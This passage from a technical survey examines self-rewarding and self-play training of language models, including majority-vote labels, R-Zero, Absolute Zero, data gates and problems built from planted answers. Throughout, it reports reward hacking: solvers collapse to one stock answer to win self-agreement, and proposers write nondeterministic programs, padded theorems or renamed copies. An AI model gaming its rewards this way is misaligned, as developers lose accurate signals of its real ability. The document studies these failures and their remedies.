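On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares the answers of two models, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with the human ranking of two answers 78.7% of the time before the first round and 81.7% after the second. The main attraction of letting the judge change with the learner, instead of freezing it, is that its judgments can improve.

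But the average answer also became 2.3 times as long. Judges tend to rate longer answers more highly, so part of the gain may come from a bias toward length that the model shares with GPT-4. A small blind comparison by human raters also favoured the later models, which suggests that GPT-4's bias doesn't explain all of the gain. Mathematics and reasoning improved little, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes existing methods of this type as poor at mathematics. Yuan and colleagues ran only two self-judged rounds and left open whether reward hacking would appear with more rounds.

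### Rewarding the most common answer

Mathematical questions usually have one short final answer, so a model can judge its work by counting instead of marking. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had the model answer each question 32 times and treated the most common answer as the label:

$$r(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer in } y \text{ is the most common one,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

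This method relies on a modest generation–verification gap, meaning that the most common of many answers is right more often than a single answer. The learner was Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained separately on three sets of questions. Its peak accuracy on held-out competition problems was about double the starting level in all three cases. For two of the sets, this matched the best result from training on true answers.

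The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder questions. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while accuracy with true answers kept improving. Training on the easier MATH set led to the same collapse after more than two passes through the data. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by much the same final answer to every question. Its reward jumped just as its accuracy fell, because identical answers always agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder case, in which a model reasoned correctly through a problem and then put "0" in the answer box.

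A weak model can exploit a reward for agreeing with itself as well as a strong one can, by giving the same answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal strategy for that reward. It takes a while to appear because, early in training, solving the problems is also a good way for the model to agree with itself.

### When ten of sixteen answers share an error

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and a model answers it 16 times, giving 14 ten times, 12 four times, and 9 and 20 once each. The verifier rewards the most common answer, so the ten answers of 14 get a reward of 1, which makes the verifier unsound on this question. The other six answers get 0, including the four correct ones, so it is also incomplete.

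The average reward is 0.625. In the simple version of GRPO, each rollout that ended in 14 gets an advantage of +0.375, and each of the others gets −0.625. The update therefore makes 14 more likely and 12 less likely.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for how far this can go in one round. They assume that training maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the current model. If the majority answer has share $p$, then training to the optimum on the current labels would raise it to

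$$p^{*}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

With $\beta=1$, a share of 0.625 becomes 0.82. A single update raises the share only part of the way, but the next vote starts from the higher share, and the next update raises it again.

The correct answer could still win a later vote by luck. If the model's probabilities match the counts above, the correct answer has about a 3% chance of appearing more often than 14 in the next 16 attempts. Once 14's share has reached 0.82 and the other answers have shrunk in proportion, the chance is below one in a thousand. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its share, that share converges to 100%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result for the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

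Experiments on single problems are consistent with this. He et al. trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence instead of the vote. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its initial answer. In the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

### Why wrong labels can still teach

Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy double on problems the model had not trained on, although the example alone suggests that a model could never learn more than its majority answers already contain. Accuracy seems to have improved because each update combines many questions, and what the model learns from the others can outweigh a wrong label on one.

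In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared the direction of the update that majority labels would produce with that of the update true labels would produce on the same sets of answers. After correcting for chance differences between samples of questions, they found that the two updates pointed the same way, within measurement error, on all five models tested. A question's own contribution to an update explained less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch of a training run with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but they estimated that the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

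If wrong labels push the model's weights in unrelated directions, their combined push grows with the square root of the number of questions. True labels share a direction, so their combined push grows in proportion to the number of questions. With 256 questions, the combined push is 16 times that of a single question for wrong labels and 256 times for true ones.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by deliberately corrupting true verdicts. They report the cosine between the update from the corrupted verdicts and the update from the true ones, which is 1 when the two have the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Flipping 20% of the verdicts at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule, so that the longest correct answers failed and the shortest wrong ones passed, lowered it to 0.29. Flipping 31% by this rule turned the update against the true one,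 with a cosine of −0.13. This gives a mechanism for why consistent false positives did more harm than random errors in earlier experiments.

In a more extreme case, He and colleagues selected 32 questions on which nearly all of the model's majority answers were wrong, and trained the model using those answers as labels. The model still improved on held-out competition problems, which is hard to explain as learning from the labels' content. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models benefit even from rewards unrelated to correctness, so some of the gains in this field may come from better habits, such as finishing the answer in the right format, rather than from better mathematics.

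Training on true labels still worked better. After 20 steps in Wilson and colleagues' main run, the majority of 64 answers was right on 77.2% of a standard set of mathematics problems, up from 74.7%, whereas true labels raised the figure to 84.5%. Errors from successive steps also did not cancel quite as well as errors within a batch, and over nine steps they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The runs were far too short to reach the kind of collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw after hundreds of steps. The two findings are compatible, because once a model drifts towards one stock answer, the wrong labels push it in the same direction and no longer cancel.

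### How long the gains last

Majority voting is one of several rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. He et al. compared it with four measures of confidence, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Performance rose and then fell with all five, but in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, because each additional word lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy, or low uncertainty about each next word, led to repetition, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once the model has started repeating it. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade. Even when the team combined the most stable settings it had found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

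*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports similar results for other models and subjects. Under prolonged training, majority voting stayed stable only when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, was trained on mathematical problems. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence.

How long training lasts before it collapses therefore depends heavily on the starting model. In He and colleagues' runs, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40, while a small model already trained on another model's reasoning kept its rewards more than 80% accurate throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as a test, one that takes little compute, of which models are worth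 training.

Collapse also depends on the number of training questions, which is a problem for large-scale training. Over 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 questions did not collapse, but models trained on 512 or more did. With few questions, a model can settle on an answer to each one separately. All its rollouts then agree, every advantage is zero and learning stops. With a steady supply of new questions, training keeps rewarding whatever makes rollouts agree on any question, and a stock answer does that best. Shafayat and colleagues offer the same explanation, and found that training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse over three passes. They could identify that third without true answers, by measuring how consistent the model's answers were.

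Collapse is also easy to catch with a little outside information. In the DAPO run, true answers for 1% of the questions were enough to stop training near its peak. The model's own reward would have been misleading, since it was highest after the collapse.

### Adding a model that sets the questions

All these loops started from questions that somebody else had written. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed those questions too. It made two copies of a base model, a proposer (called the Challenger) that sets problems and a solver that answers them, and trained them in turns.

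In each iteration, the proposer trains first while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each proposed question ten times. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

$$r=\max\!\Big(0,\;1-2\,\big|\hat p-\tfrac12\big|-r_{\text{rep}}\Big),$$

where $r_{\text{rep}}$ is a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when exactly half of the answers agree. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and a *data gate*, a filter that decides which problems may enter training, keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. Finally the solver trains on the surviving questions for 15 steps. It earns 1 when its answer matches the stored majority answer and 0 when it doesn't.

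Over three iterations, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks rose 6.5 points, from 42.6 to 49.1. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 5.5 points, and a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama gained 2.7. Training the proposer helped. When the questions came from an untrained one, the 4B model gained only about 2.4 points. In the fourth iteration, however, the 4B model lost much of its gain.

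Huang and colleagues checked the labels for samples of the generated questions against a stronger model's answers, which they treated as correct. They did this once with GPT-4o and once with Google's Gemini. The table gives the results for the 4B model.

| Iteration | Majority labels correct, by GPT-4o | Majority labels correct, by Gemini | Solver's average mathematics score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
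| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not measured | 42.2% | 46.5 |

Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini grades perfectly, and their figures differ by 8 to 14 points, but both show a large drop in label accuracy. By Gemini's grading, most of the labels in the third iteration were wrong, but the solver was still improving.

The decline came from harder questions, not from the solver getting worse at answering. The solver from the first iteration scored 59% on that iteration's questions, but only 47% on those from the third. The proposer's reward encourages this because it is highest for questions that split the solver's answers, which are also questions where a majority vote is a poor guide to the truth. The question with ten wrong answers out of 16 would earn the proposer 0.75 before any repetition penalty, and at the same level of agreement it would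 pass the data gate. The gate also discards questions on which eight or more answers agree, because they are too easy, although their labels are probably the most reliable. Overall, the gate did more good than harm, since the 4B model's mathematics score was 1.7 points lower without it. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues treat the gate and the reward as two separate influences on whether self-play stays stable.

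Bad labels don't fully explain the eventual decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first iteration, when Gemini agreed with 71% of its labels, whereas the 4B model kept improving until agreement was below 50%. Huang and colleagues conclude that no fixed level of accuracy triggers the decline, and suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety and amplifies its biases. The loss of variety may itself make bad labels more harmful. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that labels that are wrong in unrelated ways may do little damage, but a model's mistakes probably become more alike as its answers do.

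Another experiment supports this. When one set of weights was used for both roles, Gemini confirmed only 63.4% of the labels in the first iteration and 32.6% in the third, and the mathematics score fell from the second iteration on. Two copies that started out identical did better simply because they trained separately. Huang and colleagues guess that a model becomes overconfident when it sets and answers its own questions.

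### Asking several solvers

If the trouble comes from one model's biases, a second opinion might help. Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, changed R-Zero's proposer reward so that it also pays for disagreement between solvers. Each of three solvers answers a question ten times and puts forward its most common answer. The additional reward is the entropy of those three answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

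$$r_{\text{dis}}=\frac{H(a_1,a_2,a_3)}{\log 3}.$$

This reward is 0 if all three models agree, about 0.58 if two agree and 1 if all differ. It is meant to account for questions that may look easy only because one model is consistently biased on them. If that model gives the same wrong answer every time, R-Zero's own reward is zero and the proposer learns to avoid the question. A different model may answer differently, which would raise this reward above zero.

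After one iteration, the solver scored 1.34 points higher on competition mathematics than a solver trained with ordinary R-Zero, and 0.60 points lower on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems. The gain is small, and part of it could come from extra training, because the new proposer was trained for one more iteration than the baseline. Two of the three solvers were the same model, sampled with different amounts of randomness. Selvendran and Zhang did not test whether their reward prevents the decline over several iterations.

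More fundamentally, the method changes which questions the proposer writes but still labels them by majority vote, so a question that exposes a shared error can enter training with that error as its answer. Seeking out disagreement could even make the labels less accurate, but the experiment did not measure their accuracy. *OCNR*, another attempted remedy, rewards the questioner for problems unlike those it has used before. This addresses the loss of variety but does not ensure that the labels are correct.

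### Freezing the judge

He and colleagues also trained small Qwen models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Instead of counting votes, each model judged its own solutions by working through the arithmetic. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking, but they then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. The base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. This is only one, easily checked puzzle, but the result suggests that self-judging can stay reliable for longer when the model can actually check an answer and checking is easier than solving.

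He and colleagues expect more from checks outside the model, such as running a program or a proof checker, because these do not change as the model improves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, similarly ranks formal verifiers as the strongest signal for self-improvement and a model's own assessment as the weakest. But a fixed check can still become unsound when the model changes, as happened with the train puzzles.

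Self-judging loops have a weakness that a frozen builder lacks. Under majority voting, the learner's answers help determine the label, so it can make any answer count as correct by giving it often enough. If 2% of the questions in a training set have "0" as their stored label, a model that always answers 0 would earn an average reward of 0.02 against the stored labels, but 1 against a live vote. When Shafayat and colleagues used stored labels, taken from the original model's majority answers, training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. The collapse of live voting is therefore poor evidence for the argument from search, since the judge in these loops was never more limited than the learner.

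Freezing the labels has drawbacks, however. In the example with 16 answers, the stored label would still be 14, and every later model would earn the reward by repeating that error. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as live ones, but training on them produced far less of the improvement that true labels would have given. R-Zero compromises by fixing the labels for 15 steps and then taking new ones from the improved solver. That did not prevent decline over four iterations, though a sequence of separately trained models may not behave the same way.

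The success of stored labels also does not show that a frozen builder can safely train a much stronger successor. The builder was the learner's own starting point, the training was short, and the learner submitted only a final answer, which left little room for inventive exploits. Errors with a common pattern are still a danger when the builder is a separate model. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the answer-length rule turned the update against the true one even though no learner could influence the rule.

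## Absolute Zero and the tests of self-set coding problems

Problems about computer programs don't need the vote that R-Zero had to use for its labels. A model can write a program and choose an input without knowing the output, and an interpreter, the software that runs the program, then supplies the true answer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a training loop on this idea in *Absolute Zero*. One model, with a single set of weights, sets and solves the problems. Its only starting example was a function that returns its input unchanged.

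### Three problems from one program

A program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o=p(i)$ form a triplet, and each problem hides one of them from the solver. For example, the program might be a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list. In a *deduction* problem, the solver sees the function and the list [3, 9, 7] and has to predict the output, 7. In an *abduction* problem, it sees the function and the output 7 and has to find an input that produces it. The list [7, 8] is also correct, because the check runs the function on the submitted list and compares the outputs. In an *induction* problem, the solver sees half of a set of input-output pairs and a short message about the function, and has to write a program that gives the correct outputs for the other half.

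For deduction and abduction, the verifier is sound almost by definition, because the task is to match what the program does. The verifier is weaker for induction, because a submitted program can match the original on the hidden input-output pairs and still differ from it on other inputs.

The proposer writes each new program after seeing several earlier ones, with an instruction to make it different. A data gate then checks the proposal. The program has to run without an error, return something, avoid a list of packages that could harm the machine, and give the same output on two separate runs. A proposal that fails earns −1. If it passes, the solver makes several attempts, and the proposer's reward depends on the share $s$ that succeed:

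$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the solver makes eight attempts at each problem, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a problem solved once and 0.125 for one solved seven times. This setup is close to the best case for the argument from the generation–verification gap, because the proposer doesn't have to solve its own problems or write a verifier.

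Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba. Its average accuracy rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, although every training problem was about code. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems curated by people. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary RL on curated problems.

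Training the proposer raised the average score only slightly. When the team trained only the solver and prompted the model for problems, the score fell by 1.4 points. It fell by 3 points when they left the earlier programs out of the proposer's prompt, perhaps because the new programs became less varied.

### Why a program has to run twice

The gate is important because of how the proposer is rewarded. Suppose a program returns a random digit. The solver can match the stored output about one time in ten, and more training won't improve those odds. At a success rate of 0.1, the formula gives the proposer a reward of 0.9. Without the rule about two runs, problems that nobody can answer by reasoning could be among the most rewarding to write, however capable the solver became.

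Two runs don't catch every program whose output can change. A program that gives one result 90% of the time and another 10% of the time still passes 82% of the time, and a program that prints today's date will usually pass too. Zhao and colleagues used only two runs to save computing time.

Pu and colleagues measured what happens without the gate. They used Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles and trained it to predict the printed output of Python functions, which is Absolute Zero's deduction problem. They also built a simpler version of the task in a tiny language with two integer variables and 15 operators, such as addition and maximum. Every valid expression in this language evaluates to exactly one integer. The simpler version removes several complications of Python, including outputs that vary between runs and the model's knowledge of the language from its original training.

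With the gate on, a Python program could enter the training pool only if it ran successfully and printed the same output on two runs. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format could enter. The team combined these settings with two rewards for the solver. The execution reward is 1 if the answer matches the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise. The agreement reward is the share of the solver's 16 answers that match the one being scored, so it can be computed without knowing the correct answer. The proposer earned one minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

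| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward uses | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| On | Execution | Interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | Interpreter | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Execution | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Execution | Own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
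| Off | Agreement | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, all three runs that used the gate learned, while all four without it ended below 0.01, far worse than the untrained model. The models trained without the gate also got worse at predicting inputs and writing code, which they had not practised.

The two agreement runs without the gate failed much as majority voting did. Within about 200 steps, the solver's answers agreed with one another almost completely and were almost never correct.

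### How a truthful reward failed

The execution reward did not prevent this, even though the solver could earn it only by matching the interpreter's output. Without the gate, the proposer began to write programs whose output depends on Python's internal ordering of items, its display of decimal numbers, or side effects. For example, a program might turn a set of words into a list, and Python can order the words differently each time it starts. The stored output is accurate for the run that produced it, but it records only one of several possible orders. A solver that traces the program perfectly will often give another order and earn nothing. As such programs filled the training pool, the reward stopped distinguishing good reasoning from bad.

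The best evidence for this explanation comes from the small language, which cannot express programs of that kind. This restriction had part of the same effect as the gate. In that language, the two runs with the execution reward and no gate stayed near their starting level, while both agreement runs still fell. Pu and colleagues tested each of these models on 150 expressions, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the gap between 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 with it could easily be chance. The drops to 0.38 and 0.18 are much too large to be chance.

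An uninformative reward doesn't fully explain the drop, because it would normally stop a model from learning and leave it near 14%, but these models fell below 1%. The solver probably also picked up habits from the bad programs that ruined its answers to ordinary programs.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability whatever the reward, which goes further than their evidence. They ran three of the four possible combinations of rewards with the gate on, and majority voting had collapsed in earlier experiments even though the questions had proper answers. Their experiments differ from those in two ways. First, a model can often work out what a short program prints by following it line by line, so honest reasoning leads to agreement. Second, their runs were small. With eight problems per step, 700 steps cover only 5,600 problems, many of them repeats, and majority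 voting also lasted longer when it had few distinct questions to train on. A gate therefore seems necessary for Python, but it may only postpone the collapse of an agreement reward.

### A proposer with access to the truth

Without the gate, an agreement-rewarded solver collapsed faster in Python when the proposer's reward used the interpreter than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". The proposer's access to the truth affects the solver only through the choice of problems, since the solver's own reward still depends entirely on agreement. According to Pu and colleagues, the informed proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs. The solver's sixteen attempts settle on a common answer more easily for these than for messy programs, so it reaches complete agreement sooner, and after that its answers can agree without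 being correct.

This account doesn't easily explain the runs with the gate on. Every program in those runs was clean in the relevant sense, yet the same combination of rewards reached 0.67. If clean programs were enough to cause the collapse, that run should have failed too. Perhaps clean programs speed up a collapse that ambiguous programs have already started. The results in the small language don't settle the question, because the informed proposer's solver finished higher there, at 0.38 against 0.18.

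Using correct answers in one part of a training loop doesn't necessarily keep errors out of another. The proposer gets more reward when the solver is wrong, so a proposer informed by the correct answers is good at finding programs that the solver gets wrong. If the solver then trains on agreement among its own answers, it can become more confident in those mistakes.

### A gate that leaks

Real filters make errors, so Pu and colleagues also tested gates between fully on and fully off. A leaky gate admits every valid program and admits each failed one with probability $\varepsilon$. These tests used the agreement reward and a proposer that relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues tracked the *training gap*, which is the solver's agreement reward minus its true accuracy on the training problems.

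At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the training gap rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out Python problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 at $\varepsilon=0.20$, then dropped to 0.004 at $\varepsilon=0.40$. A developer watching only held-out accuracy would have seen little wrong until the leak was somewhere between 20% and 40%. A broader average over several kinds of problem was even less sensitive. It was 0.329 at $\varepsilon=0.40$, slightly above its starting value, and fell below that value only at $\varepsilon=0.70$.

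This tolerance is much lower than theory suggests for a fixed set of problems. If one treats the gate as a verifier of programs, its $J$ from *Rate or Fate?* is $1-\varepsilon$, because it never rejects a valid program. Accuracy collapsed at $J=0.6$, well above the theoretical threshold of zero. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, in which a bad program that enters the pool changes what the proposer writes next and so leads to more errors. Errors can't multiply this way in a fixed set of problems.

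Starting with a strict gate and relaxing it later didn't help. In one run the gate was perfect for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy kept up with the strictly gated run until step 400, but at step 450 it was 0.420 against 0.674. Oddly, the run with the same leak from the beginning did better, which suggests that single runs vary a good deal. But a large training gap may also be an early sign of damage that shows up in held-out accuracy only much later.

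A strict gate eventually leaves the model with few new problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the pool. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old problems, and stopped improving around step 440. Admitting some failed programs did not fix the shortage, which came mostly from a lack of valid programs at the right difficulty. Later systems have kept strict checks. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on multi-step tasks, discards any task whose completion it cannot verify and gives the proposer no reward for it.

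### Valid problems that teach nothing

Running a program twice can show that a problem probably has an answer, but not that solving it is useful. Most of these loops use the solver's success rate as a proxy for usefulness and reward the proposer based on it, and the proposer can exploit that reward.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, saw this happen in formal mathematics, where a proof checker makes the solver's reward about as sound as a reward can be. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised in proofs, on 3,323 theorems in the proof language Lean. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote an easier, related one. The proposer's reward was $1-s$, or zero if the solver never succeeded or if the problem was among the easiest 30% of the batch.

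When this was the whole reward, the proposer's theorems became long lists of alternatives, such as "A or B or C". Fewer than 10% of the original theorems had such conclusions, but the proposer's share rose above 80%, and its average conclusion became nearly ten times as long. A statement of this form is true if any one part is true, so adding alternatives is probably an easy way to complicate a problem while keeping it provable. Judged by success rate, the proposer wrote far more problems that the solver could learn from, yet the solver went on to prove fewer of the original theorems.

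The remedy was a third role, the Guide, which scored each new theorem for clarity and relevance to its target. Multiplying the proposer's reward by this score kept the lists of alternatives about as rare as in the original theorems. The estimated long-run share of theorems proved rose from 65.5% to 67.1%, a small gain given that the team treats differences below 1.1 points with caution. After 200 rounds with the whole system, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version could in four attempts at each.

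The Guide was a frozen copy of the starting model with some extra training to write its scores in the right format, so a judge did not have to improve alongside the solver to be useful. But people wrote its instructions. They watched a long trial run, noted what was wrong with the proposer's theorems, and wrote the instructions so that theorems with those faults would get lower scores. The Guide therefore protects mainly against faults people had already noticed. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will need a Guide that learns.

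They also tried leaving the proposer untrained. An untrained proposer can't learn to exploit its reward, and this setup worked better than RL without a proposer. But the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen proposer could write. With a proof checker doing the verification, useful new problems ran short long before soundness became an issue.

Zhao and colleagues had met milder versions of this problem. When they asked the proposer to build harder programs out of earlier ones, it often wrote a program that simply returned the earlier one's result. Some programs also revealed the answer in a variable that the solver could see. Performance dropped when the team deleted these variables, so they left them in. They suggest that the solver may still learn by reasoning towards an answer it can see. *Tool-R0* (2026), a similar loop for training models to use software tools, reports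 that proposals occasionally pass every automatic check but make poor training material, and that this happens less often with stronger starting models. This is mildly encouraging for environments built by capable models, although a stronger model's faults may also be harder to spot.

### The same problem in different words

A proposer can also earn reward by repeating questions. R-Zero penalises repetition, but *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty fell over successive iterations while repetition rose. The penalty compares each question only with others in its batch, so the proposer can reuse questions from earlier iterations. It also compares wording, so it treats a puzzle about chickens and rabbits as different from one about cars and wheels, even if both need the same pair of equations.

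Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, measured how much R-Zero's training narrows the range of questions a proposer writes. Mishra divided a standard set of mathematics problems into 128 groups by meaning and counted how many of them the proposer's questions fell into. An untrained proposer's questions fell into 89 groups. After R-Zero's training they fell into only 65, and one group held 951 questions, nearly all asking for the smallest $n$ that makes one polynomial divisible by another. The proposer had found a template that reliably produced questions of the right difficulty, which helps explain R-Zero's eventual decline.

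Both teams got better results by making the proposer's reward depend on earlier questions. Li and colleagues translated every question into a short program that would solve it, and penalised programs similar to those from earlier iterations. Their 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for five iterations and averaged 52.6 on mathematics, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. Mishra added a bonus for questions in rarely visited groups, which raised the number of groups reached to 107. The bonus and the count use the same map, so that increase was partly guaranteed. The score on MATH-500, a standard benchmark, was 81.0%, only 1.4 points higher than R-Zero's. *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (2026) gives some theoretical support for using past questions. In its model, a solver can forget whatever it isn't currently practising, and a proposer that stores just the previous problem can tolerate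 more training error than one that uses only nearby success rates.

The proposer's problems can lose variety while the solver's scores are still rising. In a similar loop, *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that nearly all of the proposer's loss of variety happened between the first and second iterations. R-Zero's 4B solver was still improving in its third iteration. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes stagnation to a lack of new, learnable information in the problems rather than to badly tuned rewards.

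### Rewarding problems for where they move the solver

Adjusting the target success rate doesn't seem to solve this. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, 2025) gave Absolute Zero's proposer a reward that, like R-Zero's, peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. Final accuracy fell by about 2%. The success rate measures only how difficult a problem is, and a solver can learn very different things from two equally difficult problems.

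*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces difficulty with an estimate of what a problem would teach. It takes a small set of reference problems with known solutions and computes $g_{\text{ref}}$, the gradient of the solver's error on them. The gradient shows which changes to the weights would alter that error fastest. It then computes the same quantity, $g(x)$, for a proposed problem $x$ and a verified solution, and rewards the proposer by how closely the two directions match:

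$$r(x)=\cos\big(g(x),\,g_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

A value near 1 means that a small training step on $x$ should also reduce the error on the reference problems. Proposals that the solver always or never gets right receive no such reward.

In Absolute Zero's coding loop, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this reward beat the original by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, averaged over three runs. The mathematics gain is uncertain because the *CompassPlay* runs varied by about 2.9 points. The new reward also needs more computation, and with equal computing time the leads shrink to about 1.0 and 0.7 points. A single comparison run that trained only the solver scored slightly higher on mathematics than training with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, which again suggests that rewarding difficulty adds little.

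The new reward could also be exploited. For theorem proving, *CompassPlay* used no outside reference problems. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reward compared the gradient for the new theorem with the gradient for that one. The easiest way to match the gradient was to resubmit the same theorem with the names changed. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near copies. Multiplying the reward by the share of wording that differed from the original brought this below 0.5%. With this correction, the solver proved as many theorems in 93 iterations as it had with the difficulty reward in 150, though after 150 iterations its lead was only 21 theorems out of 3,323. In the coding loop, the proposer could not copy the reference problems because they were not in its prompt.

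### What the interpreter takes over from the builder

These experiments only partly test the optimistic argument, because the solver had little chance to cheat. It submitted a value, a short program or a proof, and had no files to search or scoring script to alter. Nearly all the exploits came from the proposer, through its choice of problems. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and a larger model with tools might find ways to score that these models missed.

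Absolute Zero and the experiments by Pu and colleagues also used the same weights for the proposer and the solver, so the solver could never become more capable than the proposer. The solver may not have become much more capable than it was at the start, either. Chae and colleagues found that Absolute Zero's training made success more likely in one or a few attempts, but with many attempts the model without this training did at least as well. They tested only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Bailey and colleagues' frozen proposer is closer to the case of a weaker model building environments for one that keeps improving, but even there Lean did all the checking.

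Few subjects have an interpreter or a proof checker that can do this work. The 2026 survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* points out that without one, it is unclear how to measure even the difficulty of a task. Bailey and colleagues note that a proposer would in general have to supply a reward function along with each problem. For an ordinary programming task, that means writing the tests. Running the tests twice would show whether they give the same result each time, but not whether that result is correct.

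## Problems built backwards from a known answer

Instead of having an interpreter compute the answer, a builder can choose the answer first and build the problem around it. Suppose it picks the primes 1009 and 2003 and multiplies them to get 2,021,027. The successor must then find two whole numbers greater than 1 with that product. Multiplying is quick, but finding the factors takes a search that gets much longer as the primes grow. The verifier multiplies the two submitted numbers and compares the result with 2,021,027. A more capable successor still can't get a wrong pair accepted, because the pair's product would be a different number.

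The builder still has to state the task properly. If the task doesn't require both factors to be greater than 1, the successor could submit 1 and 2,021,027, which multiply correctly, without factoring anything.

### Comparing with the answer or checking it

In a subset-sum puzzle, the solver gets a list of numbers and has to pick some that add up to a target. Suppose the builder takes 6 and 20 from the list {6, 9, 11, 15, 20} and sets the target at 26. This guarantees that the puzzle has a solution, but not that it has only one: 11+15 and 6+9+11 also make 26. A verifier that compares each submission with the planted answer rejects both of these, while one that checks that the numbers come from the list and add up to 26 accepts all three.

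Grading answers against the planted one can also teach the successor the wrong thing. If it finds the three solutions equally often, two-thirds of its correct rollouts earn no reward, and training favours whatever the rewarded ones have in common. If the builder usually plants pairs, the successor will learn to look for pairs, which reflects the builder's habits rather than arithmetic.

The builder can leave out a condition, as with the Hangzhou itinerary. Here, the verifier should also require the successor to use each number at most once. Omitting this condition does no harm when the target is 26, because no combination with repeats adds up to 26. But if the builder plants 6+9+15 and sets the target at 30, 15+15 also passes.

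A planted answer guarantees that a task can be solved, but not that its verifier is good. If the verifier checks every condition an answer must meet, the builder can discard the planted answer.

### Theorems derived forwards

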